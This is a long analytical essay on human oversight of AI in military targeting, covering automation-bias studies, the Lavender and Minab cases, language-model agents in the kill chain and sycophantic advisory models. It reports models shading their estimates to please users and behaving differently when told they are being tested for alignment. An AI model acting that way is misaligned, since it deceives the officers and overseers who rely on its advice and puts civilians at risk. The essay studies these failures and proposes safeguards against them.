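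Filler asks three things of armed forces. Commanders must understand a system well enough to know when to trust it, and one who cannot explain when it is reliable "has not earned the authority" to delegate lethal action to it. Institutions must put checks in place, such as legal review and operational limits, before anyone uses the system. Every lethal outcome must be traceable to an identifiable person who authorised it. He adds that refusing to use AI can also be wrong, because a commander who chooses a familiar but less discriminating method over an available, more precise one accepts avoidable civilian deaths.

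Albert wants a person to remain involved in each decision to kill, whereas Filler would let a weapon engage certain types of target by itself if a commander had carefully set the limits. Filler's approach suits missile defence, where nobody has time to approve each shot. It is less reassuring in a town, where something that should stop an attack may happen after the commander has set the limits. Both accept that a signature alone is worthless. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026), which also defends keeping a human in the loop, warns of the excuse that "the system selected the target".

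### Tracking, tracing and command

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It became popular at the United Nations partly because people who disagreed about autonomous weapons could all endorse it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in 2018. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is morally responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. By this standard, a driver having a seizure does not control the car, even with both hands on the wheel, because they would not brake for a child.

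Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions. *Tracking* requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. *Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

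Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. A drone that hits whatever lies beneath it when jammed fails the tracking condition, because it would do the same whether or not a crowd was there. An officer who approves each strike from a list he does not understand may still fail the tracing condition. A defensive gun that fires without approval could satisfy both conditions if it engages only incoming missiles, stops when a friendly aircraft appears, and has a commander who knows its limits.

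The conditions explain well why approval can be empty, but they leave open how responsive a system has to be. Every weapon and every soldier ignores some morally relevant facts. Liu and Xu report that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing control with command. They think "control" suggests that a person manages each movement of a machine, which becomes impossible when one soldier directs many capable robots. They follow Australian military doctrine, which treats control as authority over part of what subordinates do, while command also covers responsibility, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Their model is *mission command*, which many Western armies say they practise. A commander states the operation's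 purpose, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, then lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result.

This describes the work of directing many machines better than "control" does, but mission command depends on trust between people. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge can see that the order has become pointless because the river has dried up. He shares the commander's understanding of the campaign, and he can face a court martial for what he does on his own initiative. Hepworth and colleagues judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. Until machines can meet those principles fully, the commander has to compensate by setting narrower limits and checking more often, which looks a good deal like control.

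### How people judge when a machine advises them

Experiments can test whether an officer who approves targets really judges them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people operate a simulated armed drone. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. Participants then saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as showing an enemy or a civilian ally. One of the pictures reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed an enemy or an ally and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their minds.

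The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% of the time in the second (423 people). Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, and their final answers were not much better than chance. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and a more human-like robot gained only slightly more trust.

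The result is worse for human approval than it may look, because these participants had already formed a view before they saw the machine's recommendation. An officer who sees the recommendation first has no view of his own to compare it with. But the experiment made deference easy, since the pictures went by so quickly that people had good reason to doubt their memory. No army would knowingly buy a system that made random recommendations, and most participants were students or members of the public without training in identifying targets.

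Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested who is most likely to defer to AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. After participants answered, some received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers.

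The pattern matters for armies because a short course could move a sceptical recruit into the group that trusts AI too readily. But the participants were again members of the public, and answering a survey question about aircraft has none of the consequences of a real attack. Comparing the groups also cannot prove that teaching people about AI would change their behaviour, since those who know most about AI may differ in other ways.

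Better evidence about professionals comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Long experience reduced the effect of wrong advice, but the advice still misled experts on a kind of scan they had read for years.

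In all of these experiments, people could check the advice against something they saw or knew. An officer often has no independent view of the target. In that case, deferring to a system that is usually right may be the only reasonable response, and calling it "bias" puts too much of the blame on the officer.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 3 of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the 90 correct ones, or 4.5 on average. The force then attacks 7 wrong targets and 85.5 correct ones, so the share of strikes that are wrong falls from 10% to 7.6%.

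The table holds mistaken rejections at 5% and varies only how many wrong targets the reviewer catches. Rejecting 5% of all targets at random would leave the share of wrong targets among those approved at 10%.

| Wrong targets caught, out of 10 | Wrong strikes | Correct strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random rejection) | 9.5 | 85.5 | 10% |
| 3 | 7 | 85.5 | 7.6% |
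| 5 | 5 | 85.5 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 85.5 | 2.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 85.5 | 1.2% |

On most views, the reviewer who catches three wrong strikes is still worth having. He also blocks 4.5 correct ones, so he does more good than harm if a wrong strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a correct one is good. The danger is that others will accept more proposals because he is there. If a general accepts 200 proposals because an officer checks them, but would have accepted only 100 unchecked, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 14.

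More attention also helps only with mistakes the reviewer can see. If four of the ten wrong targets show some sign of the mistake on the screen, such as a playground, and the other six rest on a false record that looks like any other, then 6.6% of strikes would still be wrong even with a reviewer who never missed a visible sign. More reviewers reading the same record would not catch the other six either.

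### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. After a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Some of the people it marked in error had only a loose connection with a militant group, or none.

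One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", a remark that Hill and Gerras quote. According to Abraham's sources, the main check was whether the target was a man, since the militant groups had no women in their ranks. The sources also said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that it often struck these militants at home because they were easier to find there.

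The Israeli army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the requirements of international law. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

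The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A database that combines sources and ranks people by suspicion does much of what a recommendation system does. A directive can require an independent examination, and officers faced with thousands of names can still complete it in 20 seconds. But the army's denial that the system predicts who is a terrorist contradicts the officers' description of the scores, and nobody outside the army has been able to inspect the system. The consistent accounts of six insiders are substantial evidence about practice in their own units, but they cannot establish how all of the army's reviewers worked. The 90% figure is also second-hand, and it depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant.

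If the figure was right, Lavender had the same error rate as the invented system above, and about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked were marked by mistake. Checking that a target was a man would have caught very few of these mistakes. People also decided how many civilian deaths to permit, and a far more accurate system would have killed the same families alongside correctly identified militants.

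### The school in Minab

Two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, according to a United Nations fact-finding mission cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

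In March, when the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the probable cause was outdated intelligence. The building had once been part of the military base next to it. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and Defense One writes that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings, so there was no official account of what part AI had played.

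Journalists have learned more from anonymous sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data and supports decisions, to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, people who took part in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that drawing up lists of proposed targets, which had taken hours in earlier wars, now took minutes.

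People had also removed or ignored several safeguards. The Pentagon had drastically cut back an office that Congress created to prevent such accidents, and Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

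Several accounts blame people, not AI, for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports this view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Lawfare blames the Defense Department, and notes that a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after American forces misidentified them.

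On the available evidence, the mistake originated in a record that people had failed to correct for about a decade, not in AI. Maven turned the record into a recommendation, and nothing published so far suggests that software ordered or launched the attack. The former general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, though this is his own assessment, not a finding. No one has produced evidence that the language model Claude chose the school, as some people speculated in the first days.

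It is harder to say whether a slower process would have saved the children. Planners with paper maps could have trusted the same record. But a planner with an hour for each site might have looked at a recent photograph, or questioned why a Revolutionary Guard site had a playground. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting run faster than people could validate it. That fits Bloomberg's account, but confirming it would require the investigation to establish who checked what, and for how long.

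Tracking plainly failed by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, because the process did not respond to the fact that the building was a school. Tracing did not fail in the same way, since people kept the record, cut the staff and dismissed the alerts. But so many people were involved, over so many years, that no one person answers for all of it.

### Whom the approval protects

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened. Operators can thus shield a machine and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors,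 the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude mishandled the aircraft. Their mistakes were serious, but the public attention they received distracted from the role of the automation, which had left the pilots unprepared and then returned control to them at a critical moment.

An officer with 20 seconds to review each target is in a similar position, because his superiors can point to his signature if he approves a wrong one. Filler calls the benefit to those superiors a "moral car wash", in which layers of software and procedure let leaders treat a killing as technically authorised while people further down are held accountable. He argues that responsibility should follow authority, so whoever set the pace and the staffing would answer for an approval that nobody had time to carry out properly.

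That answer is right in principle, but armies do not always apply it. An official told Egypt Independent that the failures in the Minab case went back years and involved several layers. A trial of the officer who approved the target would leave most of those failures unexamined. But Elish's argument does not show that approval fails to prevent errors, because an officer who serves as a scapegoat may still catch three wrong targets in ten.

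In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) makes a more radical objection. ("Kill chain" is a common military name for the targeting cycle.) She is concerned with language-model agents, which can plan a task, use tools and revise the plan as they go. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask it to find out which. The agent would decide which cameras to consult, whether to send another drone, which of two conflicting reports to rely on, and when it had enough evidence to answer.

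Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful: they take initiative, interpret messy information, break a goal into smaller goals, and retain information about earlier events and adjust to it. Each moves a judgement from a person to the machine. An agent that decides when to ask for human help also decides which doubts are serious. An agent with a record of an earlier ambush may treat two situations differently although they look identical to the officer, who cannot easily tell whether the agent has information he lacks or has made a mistake. Hepworth and colleagues would want the same abilities in a subordinate under mission command.

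Davidovic proposes a minimum standard that human judgement must form part of the explanation of why a particular target was struck. She gives the example of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man with murder. The police told the prosecutor that someone resembling him was nearby and that he owned the same type of gun, but left out a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the police's choice of what to show her explains it. In Davidovic's view, an officer who picks from evidence that an agent has selected is in the same position, and his final approval is "little more than window-dressing".

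She answers three objections. The first is that developers exercised judgement when they built and tested the agent. She replies that the agent's goals and memory change, so any given strike is too far removed from what the developers intended. The second is that people could monitor the agent as it works. She replies that only another AI system could keep up, so people would be judging that system and not the target. The third is that a person still makes the final choice, which she answers with the story of the prosecutor.

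The story is less persuasive if the prosecutor can send for the police file. If the officer can open the original footage, ask what the agent discarded and order another look, his judgement may again explain why the strike did or did not happen. That would take time, and he would have to know what to ask for, but it means that Davidovic's conclusion depends on how an army uses the agent. She also acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have gone, and that there is no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management system she takes as her example, has a language-model agent at its centre. However, the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

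The problem can arise without an agent, as it did at Minab. There too, the final approval explains little of what happened, and the decisive step was an entry in a database. Davidovic does not think a ban on such agents is realistic. She recommends better testing, limits that no language model can interpret, and rules on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also accepts that human checks can reduce some dangers, such as those from object-recognition programs that pick a drone's target.

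### People as the bottleneck

Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, criticise human approval from the opposite side. They think people will slow good systems down and then make them worse. They illustrate this with an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they stuff the chocolates into their mouths and hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt run faster.

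In a fast war, they argue, sensors and autonomous weapons will create decisions faster than officers can make them, and each delay will make the next decision more out of date. Officers who cannot slow the process will improvise in ways the system's designers did not expect. They may bundle many small recommendations into one approval and no longer know what they are approving. They may accept whatever the machine proposes, as the Lavender officer said he did. Or they may change the system's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more cases alone or show them less information about each. Any of these keeps a human in the loop in name only. In a tightly connected system, a small change in one place can also cause failures elsewhere.

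Hill and Gerras also cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, who found that people judged job applicants to be less capable of complex thought and emotion when told that an algorithm had selected them. If the same happens with targets, a person who approves a machine's choice might show less compassion than one who found the target himself. Hill and Gerras suggest that a machine designed to be sensitive to human risk could make more compassionate choices than a person assisted by a machine without that design. A finding about job applicants is weak evidence for this, and the comparison is uneven because only the machine that works alone is designed to be sensitive to human risk.

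Their account of how people behave under pressure fits the evidence well. Their conclusion, that lethal AI acting without human intervention is probably inevitable, also assumes that the machine makes few enough mistakes on its own and that the speed is unavoidable. In the invented example, removing a poor reviewer saves time but adds three wrong strikes in every hundred proposals. Speed is unavoidable when a missile is seconds from a ship, but the school in Minab had been there for years, and the men on Lavender's lists went home at night. Commanders chose the pace in both cases, presumably because they saw an advantage in striking early and often.

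### Time, training and the screen

Defenders of human approval can accept most of this and still argue that it only shows that some arrangements are bad. In her essay for Perry World House, Kahn agrees that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security, and denies that more manual control is always safer. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. According to the manual, pilots should "remain out of the loop" but watch closely. Kahn concludes that armies should decide which tasks people do better, and shape people's conduct through testing, doctrine and training.

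The results on training are encouraging but modest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a similar argument that no technical design will secure proper judgement unless armies also prepare their people. When the machine was wrong, experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more often than right. Payment and immediate feedback also made people in Shaw and Nave's experiment more willing to reject wrong answers. Feedback is harder to get in war, because an officer may never find out who was in a house that was hit, whereas a radiologist eventually learns which patients had cancer.

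Giving officers more time to review targets is easier than Hill and Gerras suggest, at least for targets that are not about to attack. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review Lavender's 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the review would take about 12,300 hours, or about a month for 50 officers working eight-hour shifts. An army that can fight a war for months can spare them. A minimum time for each decision, or a maximum number of decisions per shift, would also help commanders see when they need more reviewers. Neither rule can ensure that an officer spends the 20 minutes thinking, and either would be dangerous in missile defence, where Filler's preset limits are the better method.

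Software designers can make the reviewer's task easier by showing the age and source of each piece of evidence, what contradicts it and what is missing. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps. If the map showed a supposed barracks as a school, the software could flag it for a person to review. This is the most promising remedy for errors like the one in Minab because it uses information from outside the faulty record. CSET suggests using several AI models in planning to challenge officers' assumptions, though models trained on similar data may miss the same things.

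A warning on a screen may not stop a strike if people are free to dismiss it. CNN's sources described alerts about old intelligence, which did not prevent the strike in Minab. A stricter design would block the strike until someone had confirmed the site from a recent source and signed for that check. Another common proposal is to have officers record their own view before they see the machine's assessment, but the participants in Holbrook's experiments did this and most still deferred to the machine.

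Armies could also test their reviewers. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A military headquarters could similarly add known errors to its lists of proposed targets, with a safeguard to stop any of them from reaching a weapon. It could then measure what share of the wrong targets its officers catch, and how that share changes when they have to review targets faster.

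## When the machine advising a commander is sycophantic

An officer may have twenty minutes to review a strike, good training and the authority to stop it, and still approve the wrong building because the software agreed with him. Keeping a person in the loop protects judgement only if the advice he receives does not depend on what he already believes. Otherwise the software repeats his view, and his superiors mistake that for a second opinion.

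### How language models came into headquarters

Armed forces have long used mathematical models to predict how weapons will perform and how battles and campaigns will turn out. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that hardly anyone had adequately validated the models that are not based on physics. Commanders still used them as an aid to thinking.

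Companies such as Palantir and Scale AI began to advertise decision-support systems built on language models. They proposed using these systems for tasks such as summarising news, mapping enemy forces, matching weapons to targets, drafting and criticising plans, and forecasting political unrest. Some early demonstrations showed a single all-purpose "battle buddy" that analysed intelligence, suggested a course of action and sent orders straight to an unmanned vehicle. Probasco and colleagues worried that officers would use such a system for tasks nobody had tested it on, partly because talking to it in ordinary language encourages them to treat it as a companion.

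Ordinary language also makes sycophancy possible. A program that labels vehicles in a drone image receives only the image, but a language model receives the officer's question too, and with it his opinion and the answer he hopes for.

These systems are now widely used. By January 2026 Google's Gemini was part of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's suite of AI tools, according to Small Wars Journal. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put Grok on classified and unclassified networks. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run advanced AI on its classified networks. One stated aim, quoted in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), is to "augment warfighter decision-making". The Dutch army is developing its own chatbot, DefGPT.

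Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how an attack might proceed with such a system. The system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. He then learns that the target is about to move, so he asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system offers one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm, and the officers weigh the estimated harm against the risk that the target escapes.

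Rosen and Anderson-Samways list sycophancy among the ways a system advising a commander could fail, because it might play down civilian casualties when an accurate figure would hinder the mission. In their example, no one has to ask a leading question for that to happen, because the request for faster options already shows what the analyst wants.

### Kwik's "digital yes-men"

In *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, examines the danger of a sycophantic model advising a commander. The institute's summary of the article, also titled *Digital yes-men* (2025), gives the example of an officer who wants to hear that there are no civilians left at a target. The model tells him so, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

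Kwik expects sycophancy to worsen an officer's existing biases in the short term. If he already believes the building is empty, the system's agreement removes his reason to look again. In the long term, Kwik expects the whole organisation to trust the system too much. This could happen if officers rate the system highly because it so often agrees with them, and their headquarters takes the ratings as evidence of accuracy and cuts the staff who used to check its answers. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it relied on users' approval before releasing its flattering update to GPT-4o.

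Kwik proposes three kinds of remedy. Developers can train a model on conversations in which someone challenges a false assumption, and penalise it for agreeing with false claims. Armies can teach officers that models tend to agree with their users, and which ways of asking make this more likely. Tools and procedures can limit the damage when a model is still sycophantic.

Kwik acknowledges that much of this is theory. Researchers have shown that models conform to users' opinions in civilian tasks, and that further training can reduce the tendency in small models. The Princeton experiment, in which people grew more confident without getting closer to the truth, supports his claim about short-term harm, though its players were guessing rules about numbers. His claim about long-term harm is a prediction about institutions, and testing it would mean following real headquarters for months or years.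 Kwik also holds that design alone can never fully deal with sycophancy. That is hard to prove, but to justify training officers he only has to show that the models they use now are still somewhat sycophantic.

### Experiments with leading questions

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that few benchmarks systematically test how language models behave in military decisions. But an experiment on hospital prices comes close to the officer's situation. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) invented five years of price data for 50 hospitals, some of which had merged, and built in a price rise after the mergers in three of six departments. They then gave the data to 14 models with one of three requests. One asked neutrally whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they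 do not. Most models received each request 30 times.

The data were identical each time, but when the user wanted to show that there had been no rise, several of the newest models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, reported a much smaller rise than when asked neutrally. The models that were most accurate under the neutral wording were often the ones that shifted most. An army that picks the model with the best test results might therefore pick one whose estimates shift to suit the user, unless the tests include leading questions.

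A defender of the models could say that they were only following instructions, since "I want to show" is partly a request for advocacy, and a lawyer given that request doesn't offer a balanced view. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present the results sympathetically without changing the estimate, and they are right about what an analyst should do. If the models were acting as advocates, that is also worse for the officer, who may pass the answer on to a commander who mistakes it for a finding.

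In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, in the role of a national leader, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He gave each model all 32 combinations of high and low values for the chance of success, support at home, civilian casualties, military casualties and cost. Half of the requests began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered every model's average rating, and the overall average fell from 20.7 to 7.3.

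The sentence also changed which fact mattered most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to the chance of success. There was no clear evidence that they gave more weight to civilian casualties.

The extra sentence did not express a user's opinion, so this is not sycophancy as defined here. A real headquarters would also supply far more context. But the result matters to buyers, because if a model detects that the army's acceptance test is a test, it may weigh casualties and success differently than it does in use.

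### Three questions about one building

Suppose an officer suspects that a three-storey building is an enemy command post. He has a satellite image showing aerials on the roof, a report of military vehicles arriving at night, and an intercepted call that places an enemy colonel somewhere in the district. He asks a language model three questions, each in a new conversation with the same files, so that earlier questions don't influence later answers.

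The commander begins by telling the model, "Confirm that this building is a command post." If the model tends to agree with its user, a yes is only weak evidence that he is right, and a no would be stronger evidence that he is wrong.

Then he asks, "What is this building most likely used for, and how sure are you?" This question does not mention a command post, so the answer may be that the building is a telephone exchange. If this answer differs from the first, the wording caused the change, because the evidence was the same.

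Finally, the officer asks the model for the strongest case that the building is *not* a command post. A model can write such a case about any building, so the case's existence is no evidence either way. He should look for specific claims he can check, such as that the aerials were there before the war or that the report of vehicles is fourteen months old. If the model offers only general remarks, such as that intelligence can be wrong, his suspicion that the building is a command post has passed a modest test.

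A hypothetical trial shows how much the commander could learn from the first two answers. A headquarters that already knows what 200 buildings are used for, half of them as command posts, asks the model both questions about each one.

| Is it a command post? | Command posts | Other buildings | Share that are command posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both questions | 85 | 20 | 81% |
| Yes when asked to confirm, no when asked neutrally | 11 | 50 | 18% |
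| No to both questions | 4 | 30 | 12% |

If the officer only asked for confirmation, the machine would say yes about 166 buildings, and 58% of them would be command posts, barely better than the 50% he started with. Also asking the neutral question splits those 166 into one group that is mostly command posts and another that mostly isn't. A building that gets a yes when he asks for confirmation but a no to the neutral question is almost as unlikely to be a command post as one that gets two noes.

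Two matching answers can still be wrong, as they are for 20 of the 105 buildings in the top row. Those errors might come from the files. For example, the old record that labelled the school in Minab as a military site could have led to the same answer to both questions. Asking for the case against might have helped there if it had led someone to check the record's date.

From this an army could derive a simple procedure for targets that are not about to attack:

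1. The software puts the neutral question to the model before the officer has typed anything about the building.
2. The officer can then ask whatever he likes, but the system stores every question, and the commander sees the questions along with the answers.
3. A second officer requests the case against and checks each factual claim in it against the original image or report.
4. If the answers conflict, nobody attacks until an analyst who has seen none of them has examined the files.

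The second step is there because an officer could keep rewording his question until he gets a yes. If each wording had an independent 20% chance of producing a false yes, five attempts would produce at least one 67% of the time. Real answers would be less independent, but the commander should still know how many attempts came before the answer she is reading.

Even a carefully worded question can still reveal the officer's view, for example through a folder named "enemy command posts" or a request for ways to strike the building. It would be safer to estimate civilian harm with a separate program that is given the weapon, the location and the number of people nearby, but not how urgent the strike is.

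### Warnings from Beijing and Washington

On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned that sycophantic AI posed a "severe threat" to military operations and that its dangers "far exceed those in daily life". As Liu reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the article said models might distort assessments and ignore alternatives to support a choice commanders had already made. It mentioned command, intelligence assessment and war games, and predicted more miscalculations, losses and collateral damage. These harms are similar to the short-term harm Kwik describes.

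Lim (2026) writes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the newspaper belongs to China's Central Military Commission and publishes nothing without authorisation. The warning is therefore good evidence of an official position, but it does not show that a sycophantic model has misled a Chinese commander. It also does not mean that the army wants less AI, since an earlier commentary in the same newspaper, which Liu also reported, cited the war against Iran as a reason to adopt AI faster.

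Defense One's March 2026 article *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* claims more broadly that worse human judgement is a deeper danger than autonomous weapons. The claim rests largely on civilian research, including the Princeton and Wharton experiments. Pierre Vandier, a French admiral who holds one of NATO's top commands, told Defense One that people who use AI more use their brains differently, and that officers must remain able to criticise what it shows them. A former senior US official who had worked on AI in combat said that safeguards for users might not be in place because the Pentagon had moved so fast.

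The same official said that after about two weeks of war, a force has worked through its prepared list of targets and commanders want to know how quickly their staff can find more. That pressure gives an officer a reason to hope the model will confirm a proposed target, and a sycophantic model would be more likely to do so. Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, had a related concern. A company official said Anthropic had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it.

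Defense One does not compare the size of the two dangers, so its ranking is unproven. The best argument for it is that language models can influence every plan and report in a headquarters, whereas an autonomous weapon affects only the attacks in which someone uses it. But the dangers overlap, because somebody has to choose the area and target types for an autonomous weapon, and an officer whose judgement has weakened will choose them badly.

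There is less evidence for the fear that officers will lose skills they no longer practise. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that AI erodes what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to take in a whole situation quickly, which they say develops through practice. Their argument is plausible, but it is based on military theory.

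### Staff officers who flatter

Human staff also tell commanders what they want to hear, and did so long before computers. In China, subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025). A sycophantic model may be no worse than an officer who is too frightened to disagree.

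We cannot assume that a sycophantic machine flatters a commander more than a staff officer would. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that models are 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's view, but that figure concerns personal advice. The people in that comparison did not depend on the user for promotion, as a staff officer depends on his commander.

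The model has an advantage over a human adviser, because an army can test it more easily. A colonel who has heard the general's opinion cannot forget it, so nobody can find out what he would have advised without it. A headquarters can give a model the same files a hundred times, with and without the general's opinion, and measure how much its advice changes. If the developer then corrects the fault, the correction applies to every copy.

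A commander usually knows that her staff want to please her, and can allow for it. She may know that one major always agrees and that another enjoys an argument. But people are more likely to mistake a machine for a neutral party. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that AI could ensure "near-absolute impartiality in political and military decisions". Language models may also make the staff harder to read. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist, told Defense One that writing with their help removes signs of who the author is. A commander may then no longer notice when a cautious analyst is unsure, because everyone's writing sounds equally smooth.

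The reply also treats the flattering colonel and the flattering model as alternatives, when the model often works from the colonel's reports. Lim argues that Xi Jinping's purges have given Chinese officers a strong reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that false reporting occurs. Lim searched about 57,000 PLA Daily articles on AI, command and party control, and found many on poor data and a growing number on fabricated data. None connected the fear the purges create with the data military AI will use. He cannot tell whether the editors have missed the connection or dare not print it.

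Lim is inferring this, since he has no example of a Chinese system that went wrong in this way. But the reasoning is sound for any system that draws on readiness reports, supply records or personnel files, because even a model that isn't sycophantic would pass on any exaggerations in them. Systems that work mainly from sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to this problem.

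## How laws and company policies require human judgement

Existing rules on human judgement in war mostly cover weapons, so a headquarters that wants its officers to ask a language model neutral questions has to write that procedure itself. Even the rules for weapons rarely require a person to approve each strike. They differ mainly in how early a person may decide and how tightly that decision must limit what the machine does afterwards.

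### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, with care and in accordance with the law of war, but they do not have to control it manually. A commander could therefore send out a weapon like the Harpy without knowing which radar it will hit.

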